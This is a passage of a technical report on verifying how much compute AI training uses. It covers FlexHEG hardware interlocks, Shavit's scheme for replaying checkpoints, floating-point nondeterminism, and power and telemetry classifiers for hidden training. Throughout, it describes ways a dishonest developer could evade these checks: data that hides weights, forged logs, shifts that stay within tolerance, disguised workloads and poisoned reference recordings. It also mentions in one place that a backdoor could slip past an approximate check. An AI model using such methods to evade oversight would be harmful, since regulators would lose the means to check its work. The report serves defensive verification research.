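| A performs 700 more, then C sends its result to A | A 2,700; B 1,000; C 500 | A 2,000; B 1,000 | A 2,000; B 1,000; C 500 |

When B's result reaches C, C's log correctly adds up to 3,500 FLOP. If each chip had kept only a running total, C's total would have been 2,500 and B would have sent 3,000. Adding the two gives 5,500, which counts A's 2,000 twice. Keeping the larger gives 3,000, which leaves out C's own 500. The two totals don't show how much work they have in common, so no rule can combine them correctly in every case.

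In the last row, A receives a message from C with an old count of 2,000 for A. A keeps its own higher count of 2,700, and its log adds up to the correct total of 4,200. Adding running totals instead would give 8,200. Keeping the higher count works because a session's count never falls, so the higher count already includes the lower one.

The result is an upper limit on the work that could have influenced the data. If A used 1,000 of its 2,000 FLOP on an unrelated job, those 1,000 still count. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge one gap, which is that the total omits work towards messages that a chip never sends. If a chip generates a thousand practice solutions and passes on only the best one, it still reports the operations for all of them, but if it finds no good solution and sends nothing, its operations are not counted.

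The log is small. Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session ID and 12 for the count, so a million sources take 28 megabytes, which Petrie and Aarne round to 30. They compare this with the gigabytes that accelerators typically send each other. A fast network card, which handles 100 gigabytes a second, could send the log in 0.3 milliseconds.

Restarts would make the log longer, because each session has its own entry. Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 16,000 GPUs and had 466 interruptions in 54 days. If every GPU had started a new session each time, the log would have grown to about 7.5 million entries, or 209 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting intermediate machines summarise groups of counts, which would shorten the log.

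The scheme also needs protection against forged logs. The interlocks encrypt their messages and attach a code that reveals any change, using keys that the guarantee processors exchange at the start. To save effort, each sender uses the same key with all its recipients, so an attacker who broke into one recipient could forge messages from that sender. A forged low count would do little harm where other interlocks already had a higher one. But a forged high count would spread through the cluster permanently, and might stop a legitimate run by making it appear to have reached its limit. Petrie and Aarne propose that senders occasionally sign a summary of past messages with a private key that nobody else has.

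### Earlier computation hidden in outside data

Training text, users' questions and saved files can enter the cluster from outside without being logged. A developer could train a model up to a limit, export the weights, restart the chips and bring the weights back in labelled as "training data", so that the count starts again from zero.

One of the two remedies Petrie and Aarne offer is an audit. The interlock records the size of the incoming data and its hash, a short digital fingerprint. An auditor inspects samples, checks that people produced the data, and signs a statement containing the same hash. Text written by another AI model would be a problem, because training that model was also earlier computation. If the other model ran on FlexHEG chips, its text could come with a log.

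The other remedy is a delay, so that the auditor only has to confirm that the hash already existed some months ago. A dated entry on a public blockchain would also prove this. Small amounts of data could enter without either check, as long as the interlock keeps a running total. An allowance of a few gigabytes would not let through the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which take up 810 gigabytes in a 16-bit format.

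Petrie and Aarne give the example of a system that halts each run at 10²⁶ FLOP and delays outside data by three months. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take ten runs with nine waits between them, or at least 27 months plus computing time. Petrie and Aarne instead count ten restarts and give a minimum of 30 months. With 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, each run takes about 29 days, so the project would take about three years, compared with nine and a half months without the waits.

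The delay slows down any one model, but the chips can train other models while it waits. If each one-month run is followed by a three-month wait, four models could take turns on the same cluster. A developer willing to plan that far ahead would lose almost no computing capacity.

Petrie and Aarne think a delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop a developer from secretly combining two clusters during a run, because chips that train a model together usually exchange data constantly. The delay would be much less effective against training schemes in which groups of machines work separately for many steps between merges.

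### Where each chip's own count comes from

The scheme assumes that every interlock has an accurate FLOP count for its own accelerator. Petrie and Aarne list performance counters, the kernel code, power use and "other methods" as possible sources. Counters depend on circuits inside a closed chip, and power use gives only an approximate count. Kernel code gives a more precise count. If a kernel multiplies two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices in the ordinary way, the guarantee processor can calculate that this takes 2 billion FLOP. But that count is correct only if the accelerator runs the kernel it received.

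Compute graph declaration would reduce the need for that trust. A compute graph records a program's operations and the data that passes between them. The developer declares each operation, and the guarantee processor recalculates a random part of the result. In the example above, checking one number in the output matrix takes about 2,000 FLOP, a millionth of the original work. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be able to double-check one of the 192 processor blocks on a Blackwell chip (the generation that includes the B200), which requires about 0.5% of the chip's computing power. Rounding differences complicate the comparison, as they do when a verifier re-runs training steps.

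A developer can declare the whole graph in advance only if the program's path doesn't depend on its data. This excludes mixture-of-experts models, in which each token determines which parameters are used. Their developers would have to declare operations one by one as the chips perform them. If each chip produced roughly 10 kilobytes of declarations a second, 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte a second, too much for each device to store. A FLOP total is one of the few summaries the devices can compute as they go.

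Recalculation confirms that a declared result is correct, but not that the accelerator did no other work. Undeclared work would be useful only if its results eventually left the chip, so the interlock would also have to match all data leaving the chip to a declared operation.

### Which parts depend on timing

The counting scheme doesn't need synchronized clocks, because the interlocks compare counts rather than timestamps and the merged log is the same whatever order the messages arrive in. The accelerators could run at different speeds or have no global clock.

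Rules that involve dates, such as the three-month wait for outside data or a requirement to install updates every few months, do need a clock that the owner cannot change. The 2024 memo calls for a real-time clock, which keeps calendar time, protected by the same tamper detection as the rest of the device. Petrie and colleagues note in their 2024 report that the battery for the tamper sensors could also power the clock. They consider using a cycle counter instead, but an owner could secretly leave the chip unused to save up time. The trusted clock is part of the guarantee processor, so this requirement does not apply to how the accelerator keeps time.

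Checking individual operations is much more sensitive to timing. Suppose the guarantee processor reads a block of memory to confirm the result of a multiplication. An honest developer could fail the check if the processor reads before the result is there or after the next operation has overwritten it. A dishonest developer could put the right values in memory just before the check and replace them afterwards.

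Accelerators overlap their tasks, which makes this harder. The guarantee processor could make the chip pause for each check, but this would lower utilisation, and Petrie and Aarne worry about banning efficient methods because they are hard to verify. They would start by measuring exactly when kernels run and when memory changes on several types of accelerator. Overlap matters less for the FLOP total, since a chip-wide count includes every operation, whichever task it belongs to.

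Streaming can make even the total wrong, because the log goes out before the data. The accelerator may keep calculating while the data leaves, and that new work could affect the later part of the message. Petrie and Aarne would add an allowance to the count in advance and stop the stream if the chip exceeded that allowance. For example, a gigabyte takes 10 milliseconds to send at 100 gigabytes a second. A chip that sustains 400 TFLOP/s performs 4 × 10¹² FLOP in that time, so the log would overstate its count by at most that much. The error doesn't build up, because other interlocks keep the highest count rather than adding counts together. Across 100,000 chips it would total about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or four billionths of a 10²⁶ FLOP limit.

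The interlock would also have to hold back incoming data until the outgoing stream had finished, so that the new data couldn't influence that stream. This could reduce performance more than the allowance does, because chips in training often send and receive at the same time.

### Using the design on other chips

Session IDs, logs and hashes don't depend on the accelerator's architecture, so the same interlock could in principle serve a GPU, a TPU or an asynchronous chip. The local count would need new engineering for each new chip, because the counters, the kernel code and the relationship between power and arithmetic all differ. Recalculation carries over more easily, provided that an ordinary processor can repeat the chip's operations.

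Keeping the higher count works for any quantity that only rises, including synaptic operations, but adding up the log at the end requires a common unit. If one chip reported FLOP and another reported synaptic operations, the log would need two totals, or the rules would need to specify a conversion.

The restart in step 1 also works only if memory loses its contents when the power is off. A chip that stores weights in non-volatile memory would keep them through the restart, so the interlock would have to erase them or carry over their old log. Some proposals would build the guarantee processor into high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory chips beside today's accelerators. They would not help with a design that keeps all its memory on the main chip.

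### Cost, performance and lead time

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers might accept a 1–2% rise in costs in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations, and 20% if leaders strongly backed the scheme. They expect encryption to be one of the larger burdens. They estimate that encrypting an H100's traffic would take about 0.5% of its computing power for PCIe, 3% for NVLink and 11% for memory. Dedicated circuits might reduce this overhead, and checking only a random sample of messages would reduce it further but give less protection.

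Commercial demand has since weakened the objection about encryption. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts all the connections among its 72 GPUs. FlexHEG's guarantee processor would still need to control the keys to read the traffic or attach its logs.

Maintenance may be a harder problem. Hardware faults caused most of the unexpected interruptions in Llama 3's training, and technicians cannot simply open a sealed box to replace a part. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues proposed giving each accelerator its own enclosure so that technicians could swap the whole unit. Larger enclosures might contain spare chips. A false alarm is also more serious if the response is to destroy the accelerator.

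*Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, which Dalrymple wrote with Nora Ammann for the Washington think tank IFP, rejects zero-knowledge proofs for now as a way to get the same results without new hardware. These proofs let a prover demonstrate a claim mathematically without revealing the data behind it, but they still require far too much computation for AI workloads.

The long lead time is the most serious practical objection. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development. If manufacturers started at the end of 2026, the change would be complete between about September 2030 and late 2034.

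Petrie and Aarne reply that an outside team could modify network cards and add enclosures to existing machines. They put the cost at $10 million to $100 million and think deployment could take two to four years if the parts fit existing systems easily. Their estimates for the separate projects add up to at least 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts. Retrofitted parts would be easier for an attacker to disconnect.

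### Prototypes

The 2024 memo set a goal of having convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues described an early proof of concept built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit. It was a starting point for other researchers and was not meant to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes detailed power measurements. This prototype is much simpler than an interlock that follows data through a cluster.

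Most of the known funding has come from philanthropy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) describes a grant round specifically for FlexHEG research. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offers $2 million to $10 million for a wider range of designs, prototypes and enclosures. In a post by jonathan h., TamperSec, which develops enclosures for AI hardware, has advertised for engineers to design and prototype them. Ammann and Dalrymple want a publicly backed programme modelled on the US defence research agency DARPA.

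*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (April 2026) still listed tamper-proof enclosures and memory-monitoring chips among proposed solutions. Encrypted links between GPUs are now sold commercially, but a FlexHEG system would also need a trusted local count of operations and an enclosure that can withstand a determined attacker and the heat of an AI chip.

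## Re-running parts of a training run on GPUs

A verifier could check training compute without FlexHEG's local count of operations. The developer would describe the training run in detail, and the verifier would repeat parts of it. If the repeated parts produce the same weights (the values of the model's parameters), the verifier can calculate the training compute from the description. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a scheme of this kind that also includes chip inspections.

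### Shavit's scheme

The scheme has four steps:

1. Firmware pauses each chip at random moments, on average once every ten days in Shavit's example, and copies the weights in its memory. A large model takes up many chips, so this snapshot contains only a piece of it. The firmware stores a hash of the snapshot where the owner cannot change it, and the owner keeps the snapshot itself.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript. It contains the training settings, the starting point of the random number generator, the data in the order of use, and full copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals.
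3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register of owners, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. For every hash, the developer must supply a matching snapshot and transcript.
4. The verifier picks some segments of the run, each between two neighbouring checkpoints. It loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the training steps that follow and compares the result with the later one. This happens on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, so the developer's secrets cannot leak.

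The transcript gives the size of the model and the amount of data in each training step, so the verifier can count the operations in every step and add them up. A developer would struggle to understate the total by leaving steps out, because the remaining steps, when replayed, would no longer lead from one checkpoint to the next. To stop a developer from splitting one long run into several short ones that each continue from the last one's weights, Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that the verifier can regenerate from a short seed.

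The inspections are meant to catch runs that the developer doesn't declare at all. Suppose the limit is 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the owner of 100,000 H100s secretly trains a model using twice that much compute. Only snapshots from the second half of the run would prove a violation. If the second half takes a year, it needs at least 4,030 chips, or 4% of the owner's H100s, even at 100% utilisation. A chip in the run has a 95% chance of storing at least one snapshot in any 30-day period, so each inspection has about a 3.8% chance of finding evidence. About 60 inspections over the year would have a 90% chance of catching the run.

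This guarantee covers only the chips that have the snapshot firmware. Shavit would exempt some chips, because the firmware cannot reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. At every clock tick, the firmware would have a tiny probability of taking a snapshot, so an asynchronous chip would need a different random trigger.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, is harder to verify by re-running. The developer cannot commit to the training data in advance because the data don't exist yet. Repeating only the learning steps also leaves out the computation used to generate the attempts, which was most of the computation for AlphaGo Zero. The verifier would have to re-run samples of this generation too, which is a form of inference (using a model to produce output).

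### The chance of catching a false segment

The developer must submit hashes of the whole transcript before the verifier chooses segments, or it could prepare only the chosen ones. If k of N segments are false and the verifier re-runs s of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is:

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) ÷ C(N, s)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) uses this formula to audit companies that fine-tune, or further train, existing models for clients. The table applies it to a run of 200 segments.

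| False segments | Chance of catching one with 10 checks | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 180 |
| 5 | 22.8% | 74 |
| 10 | 40.9% | 41 |

Checking 10 of 200 segments repeats 5% of the run. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, that would keep 1,000 H100s busy for about 145 days at 400 TFLOP/s each. Dividing the run into shorter segments means checking takes much less compute, because the chance of catching a false segment depends mainly on the number of checks and the share of segments that are false. If 5% of 20,000 segments are false, 45 checks give a 90% chance of catching one and would take the same chips about six and a half days.

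But shorter segments require more storage. A checkpoint must include the state of the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues note in *Verde* (2025) that for the common optimizer Adam, this state is twice as large as the weights. A checkpoint of Llama 3.1 405B in a 32-bit format would therefore be about 4.9 terabytes. Two hundred checkpoints would need about one petabyte (a thousand terabytes), and 20,000 would need about 97 petabytes.

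A developer could also hide all its extra compute in one segment, by claiming that 1,000 steps lead from one checkpoint to the next when it actually took 100,000. Checking 45 of 20,000 segments at random would have a 0.2% chance of finding the false one. But so much extra training would probably change the weights by an unusual amount, so a verifier could check the segments with the largest changes. This is an old idea in proof of learning, the line of research Shavit builds on.

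Xia and colleagues tested a system that mixes random and targeted checks. It concentrates on training steps with unusual changes in the weights or the prediction error, but also samples the rest. In fine-tuning runs on a model with 7 billion parameters, it flagged 9 of 15 steps with a falsified learning rate (the setting for how far each step moves the weights), but only 1 of 15 steps that the provider had skipped. In tests on a smaller model, targeting cut audit time by 49% and 67% when it picked out the false steps well, but added 38% when it missed them. The system also identifies suspicious steps using figures that the provider reports and could smooth out.

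Sampling only helps if a false segment fails when the verifier re-runs it. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) defines dishonest spoofing as producing a passing record with less computation than the real training took. Shavit's problem is harder, because a developer hiding a forbidden run already knows the true transcript and might spend twice as much on a convincing false one as on the training itself. Researchers have already fooled the original proof-of-learning checks. Shavit leaves a provably secure method as an open problem, but suggests that verifiers could keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

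### Why an honest replay can differ

Even an honest developer may fail an exact comparison, because rounding can make the result of a floating-point sum depend on the order of the additions. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart, so 10⁸ + 1 rounds back to 10⁸. Therefore (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1.

Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication can be the sum of thousands of products, and a GPU may divide that sum among several cores. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes one operation that can make the order of addition vary, called an atomic add. Each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, and the finishing order can change from run to run, for example because of delays in fetching data from memory.

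Most kernels in language models avoid atomic adds. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one GPU, every result was identical to the last bit. The main exception is a common kernel for the backward pass of attention, which is part of training. A widely used alternative avoids atomic adds but performs 40% more FLOP, so making this part of a run repeatable can increase the run's training compute.

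The order also changes when the software uses a different kernel. With a small batch (the set of examples that a chip processes together), a GPU may split each sum among more cores to keep them busy. Thinking Machines Lab identifies this as the main reason AI services give different answers to the same question, since the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service. The problem also occurs on CPUs and TPUs.

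Changing the chip model adds further differences. GPUs with different numbers of cores split sums differently, and some chips calculate a × b + c with one rounding where others round twice. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) reports that results differ between generations of Nvidia GPUs even for a single matrix instruction.

These differences build up during training. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software, data order and random seed. Each type of GPU could repeat its own results exactly, but the weights on different types drifted further apart as training continued.

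All these chips have clocks, but a clock only determines when a circuit can take its next step, not which core receives its data first or how the software divides a sum. Even an asynchronous chip could give repeatable results if it always added numbers in the same order. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between determinism, which means getting the same result every time on the same machine, and reproducibility, which means getting the same result bit for bit on different hardware. A verifier with the same GPUs and software as the developer may need only determinism.

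### Making the replay exact

Srivastava and colleagues get matching results from different GPUs by calculating in 64-bit arithmetic and rounding to 32 bits after each layer of the model. This removes most small differences, but GPUs can still round a value near a rounding boundary in different directions. For example, if one GPU calculates 2.4999 and another 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded the values near a boundary, and the verifier rounds them the same way.

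The method produced identical weights on all three GPU types, for an image model with 23 million parameters and the language model GPT-2 with 117 million. The verifier needed only 20 to 25 corrections per training step, but the developer couldn't predict which ones, so it had to log far more. The logs for GPT-2 came to about 18 to 22 megabytes per 512-token step. At the lower rate, training even a model as small as GPT-2 on Llama 3.1's 15.6 trillion tokens would produce about 550 petabytes of logs. Because the verifier follows the developer's logged rounding decisions, a dishonest developer also has some freedom to choose among slightly different models.

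The AI company Gensyn instead fixes the order of additions with its RepOps library, which Arun and colleagues introduced with Verde. A GPU can still calculate different entries of a matrix in parallel, but it adds up the products for each entry in a set order. This works for both training and inference. With RepOps, training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory and 374% longer on the older T4. This version supported only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU.

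Verde uses RepOps to settle disputes between two companies that have each trained the same model. A referee compares hashes of their checkpoints to find the first training step where they disagree, then finds the first operation in that step where they disagree and recalculates only that operation. The method works only if at least one of the companies is honest, and training the model twice at least doubles the compute. That would be a lot of extra compute for a frontier model, but a verifier that re-ran only one segment of the training could use the same method to locate a discrepancy within it.

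Gensyn later extended RepOps to a cluster. Donaghy and colleagues trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, on 48 H100s and published hashes for every training step. They fixed the order in which results from different GPUs are combined, so one machine can do each GPU's work in turn and reproduce a whole step. Anyone can do this on an ordinary CPU, an Nvidia GPU or an Apple computer. A verifier with a much smaller cluster than the developer's would need to be able to reproduce steps this way.

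Training was about five times slower than with standard software on the same cluster, not counting the hashes, which added about 6 seconds per step. Most of the arithmetic used 8-bit integers because a 16-bit version would have been even slower. Training Open-1B on 400 billion tokens took about 4 × 10²¹ operations by the 6 × N × D formula, a ten-thousandth of the total for Llama 3.1 405B. Utilisation was about 5%, so an estimate from chip-hours that assumed the more usual 40% would be eight times too high.

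For inference, Thinking Machines Lab wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With ordinary kernels, a model gave 80 different answers to the same question asked 1,000 times, at a setting that should have removed all randomness. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with an improved version of the kernels and 26 seconds with the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used inference program, built on this work. Such kernels would help a verifier re-run the attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning, but they don't guarantee the same result on another type of GPU.

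*Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces the matrix arithmetic of Nvidia GPUs bit for bit on a CPU, without changing the developer's kernels. This would help a verifier that doesn't have the developer's type of GPU, although a CPU is far too slow to repeat more than small parts of a large run.

### Chips with a schedule fixed in advance

The chip company Groq removed most of the timing uncertainty from its hardware. *Think Fast* (Abts, Ross and colleagues, 2020) introduced its Tensor Streaming Processor, which Groq describes as a "simple and deterministic processor". A compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions for the chip, plans the whole execution beforehand. Groq's *Determinism and the Tensor Streaming Processor* explains that the chip has no reactive components, which are parts that adjust timing while a program runs. For example, it has no caches, so the time to fetch data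 doesn't depend on what the chip did earlier.

The same approach works across several chips. Zellic's *You may have seen Groq's recent demo, with state-of-the-art LLM inference speed* explains that one chip sends its data at a set instruction and the other receives it at a set instruction. The chips don't need the requests and acknowledgements that circuits in an asynchronous chip exchange.

With a fixed schedule, every addition happens in the same order each time, so a second chip of the same kind should give identical results, though a replay on a GPU could give different ones. The schedule would also make operations easier to count. Electronic Design's *Groq's AI Accelerator Eyes Hyperscalers, Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the running time and power needs are known once the program has been compiled. A verifier with the compiled program could count its arithmetic instructions before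 the run and investigate any run that took longer than planned, but would still have to confirm that the chip ran that program.

Groq's chips are known for inference, not training frontier models. Nvidia, whose GPUs schedule much of their work as they run, agreed in December 2025 to buy Groq's assets for about $20 billion, according to a news report cited in *TauLang* (2026).

### Accepting small differences

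A verifier can also let the results differ by a small amount. *SciCheck* (2026) does this for training by re-running a segment and measuring the distance between the replayed and recorded weights, divided by the distance the weights moved during the replay. To set the tolerance, the verifier repeats segments of its own honest run and multiplies the largest error by a safety margin. If honest replays are off by up to 1% and the margin is 3, any segment with an error below 3% passes.

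The best-tested methods are for inference. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, so both should choose the same tokens. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. When a provider secretly used a copy of the model with weights compressed to 4 bits, the method could distinguish this from honest inference almost perfectly within 300 tokens. The method adds no work for the provider, and the verifier can process a finished text several times faster than the provider generated it.

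Karvonen and colleagues also showed that allowing for different hardware weakens the check. For one model, when they accepted results from both A100 and H200 GPUs as honest, they had trouble detecting a slight change in how randomly the provider chose tokens. When the provider and the verifier used the same H200 setup, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) set a separate tolerance for each operation, such as a matrix multiplication. One version uses the largest rounding error mathematically possible. The other uses errors measured on four types of GPU and is 100 to 1,000 times stricter for transformers. They then attacked both versions by making small changes that stayed within the tolerances. Up to 2.4% of attacks on an 8-billion-parameter model succeeded in changing its output under the mathematical tolerances, and none succeeded under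 the measured ones.

The table summarises the costs of these methods, apart from the cost of the replay itself.

| Method | Used for | Match required | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged rounding (Srivastava and colleagues) | Training | Exact | 1.2–1.4 times the training time, plus large logs |
| RepOps on one GPU (Arun and colleagues) | Training and inference | Exact | 1.7 times the training time for a 1-billion-parameter model on an A100 |
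| RepOps on a cluster (Donaghy and colleagues) | Training | Exact | About 5 times the training time, plus hashing |
| Batch-invariant kernels (Thinking Machines Lab) | Inference | Exact on the same hardware and software | 1.6 times the running time |
| Comparing tokens (Karvonen and colleagues) | Inference | Approximate | None for the provider |
| Limits for each operation (Yao and colleagues) | Inference | Approximate | 0.3% longer response time |

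### What a tolerance leaves unproved

A segment that passes an approximate check may still contain undeclared work. Each replay starts from the developer's own checkpoint, so it doesn't correct for changes the developer made in earlier segments. If the tolerance is 3% of the distance the weights normally move in a segment, a developer could shift them by that much in each of 200 segments. If all the shifts went in the same direction, they could add up to the movement of six ordinary segments. Yao and colleagues found that small errors did not naturally build up, but they tested inference, where a dishonest provider has no chain of checkpoints to alter.

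The distance the weights move is also a poor measure of the compute used to move them. A developer might use a lot of compute searching for a small change that has a large effect. Donaghy and colleagues argue that approximate checks could miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, because a few training examples are enough to create one. An exact replay would expose any change to the recorded steps, but it would not show how many alternatives the developer tried before choosing those steps.

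Analogue circuits would need a wider tolerance because they represent numbers as voltages or currents, which vary with temperature, electrical noise and small differences between chips. If honest replays differed by up to 10% instead of 1%, the same threefold safety margin would raise the tolerance from 3% to 30%, and much more undeclared training could pass.

Spiking chips can have a similar problem if the order of events affects the result. Suppose a neuron has a value of 8 and fires when it reaches a threshold of 10. Two spikes arrive, one adding 3 and the other subtracting 2. If the positive one arrives first, the value rises to 11 and the neuron fires. If the negative one arrives first, the value falls to 6 and then rises to 9, and the neuron doesn't fire. The missing spike can change the behaviour of every neuron that would have received it. A chip can avoid this by adding up all the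 inputs for a time step before comparing the total with the threshold. Loihi 2 works in such time steps even though it has no global clock.

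## Measuring a chip from outside: power, network traffic and response time

Re-running a training step tests the developer's own record of it, so it cannot reveal work that the record leaves out. Measurements taken outside the chip might reveal that work. A verifier could record how much power a chip draws, what data passes over its network links and how quickly it responds to a challenge. These methods don't need a meter inside the chip, so they could work on chips already in data centres, but most of them are better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing than how much.

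### Where the 95% figure comes from

Workload classification means inferring from such measurements what kind of job a chip is running. Ansari gives 95% as the accuracy of identifying AI training this way, but the figure originally measured how accurately a classifier could identify which neural network a job used. Ansari took it from *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which describes it as the accuracy of "distinguishing AI workloads across ten different model architectures". The original result is in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022). All the jobs in that test were deep-learning jobs, so it does not measure how often a classifier would mistake climate models or other non-AI work for AI training.

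The data came from a research cluster at MIT. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (2021) made the cluster's monitoring logs public, and *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the labelled part. It contains 3,430 jobs that researchers ran on Nvidia V100 GPUs and labelled by hand. The jobs cover ten families of neural network in 26 variants. Most are image networks, and one family, U-Net, accounts for 42% of the jobs. The only language models are BERT and a smaller version of it. The whole cluster had 448 of these GPUs, so nothing in the data resembles a frontier training run.

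Tang and colleagues classified each job from one minute of its data. They reached 93% accuracy with the middle minute but only about 83% with the first, perhaps because all jobs start by loading data. Weiss and colleagues passed 95% by summarising the whole recording, so a job has to finish before their method can classify it. They used seven readings from each GPU: two for utilisation, two for memory, two for temperature and one for power. Ansari also lists network bandwidth among the signals used to reach the figure, but the data did not include it.

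The test may also have been too easy. Many jobs used several GPUs, so the 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 recordings. Weiss and colleagues seem to have divided the recordings, not the jobs, between the training set and the test set. Nearly identical recordings of the same job could then have ended up in both sets.

Heim and colleagues had their own doubts about using the result, because researchers' jobs are more uniform than those of paying customers and the studies covered few hardware configurations. They also thought a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

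### Newer tests, including disguised training

In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested classifiers on disguised workloads. Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) did so in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They read nine standard counters once a second on nine models of Nvidia GPU. Their 1,404 runs included training, inference, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining, with some jobs spread over eight GPUs. The classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

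The classifier would still raise many false alarms when hidden training is rare. It caught 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other workloads. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 GPUs in a data centre are secretly training. A single check of every GPU would catch about 99 of them but also flag about 303 that were not training, so about three in four alarms would be false.

Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on each of 20 families of disguise after training it on the others. Average accuracy was 92%, but it fell to 43% on the hardest disguise. The counters are on the GPU, so the results hold only if some other mechanism protects the readings from the owner.

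An external probe avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one H200, a successor to the H100, and sampled it ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was a dip in power draw when the optimizer updates the weights, because the GPU is then mostly waiting for memory.

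Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways of disguising training. The classifier still caught at least 99% of training with three of them. With the fourth, it caught 48 to 88%, depending on the model, and at least 98% once they added a rule for detecting the dip. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69%, so a hidden run would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours. Even an imperfect detector can therefore make cheating require more computing time. But these results come from a single GPU and a limited set of disguises.

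### Checking for undeclared work

A classifier needs examples of training, and ideally of disguised training too. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only the work an operator had declared and flagged anything that looked different. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* also tests a method that learns from one class of work, using power readings from a single GPU.

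In Kimpson's test, the declared work was inference and idling on an H200. During a day of monitoring, the system detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, usually within about 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the model had only 168 million parameters, and the disguises did not adapt to the detector.

The weak point is the reference recording. If the verifier forgets to record idling, the system raises an alarm almost every time the chip is idle, so the mistake is obvious. But the operator might secretly train a model while the verifier makes the recording. In one test, Kimpson added 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold. The system then missed all of the best-hidden training and raised no extra false alarms that would have revealed the problem. A verifier would have to supervise the recording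 and test the system with known training that closely resembles the declared work.

An alarm in this system means only that the work was undeclared. Scientific computing triggers it too, as does a training run that throws away all its updates.

All these probes sit on or beside the GPU. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) instead considers a meter on the power supply to a whole facility. Large training runs alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, which makes the facility's power use rise and fall. In simulations, the paper's method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter needed only two readings a second.

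The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small experiments, models trained with this disguise needed 93% to 267% more compute to learn as much. Nobody has tried the method on a real multi-GPU facility. Other machines with a similar rhythm would also trigger it.

### From power to a number of operations

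None of these methods gives a FLOP total. To get one from power, a verifier needs to know how much energy each operation takes. In a clocked chip, most of the energy that depends on activity goes into changing the voltage on wires and transistors. The usual formula for the chip's power is:

power = α × C × V² × f + static power

C is the circuit's capacitance, a measure of how much charge it takes to change the voltage. V is the supply voltage, f is the clock frequency, and α is the share of the capacitance that switches in a typical clock cycle. Static power is what the chip draws even when nothing switches. If the chip performs N operations per cycle, it performs N × f per second. Dividing the first term by this rate gives the energy per operation:

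energy per operation = α × C × V² ÷ N

At the same voltage, doubling the clock speed doubles both the switching power and the number of operations per second, so the switching energy per operation stays the same.

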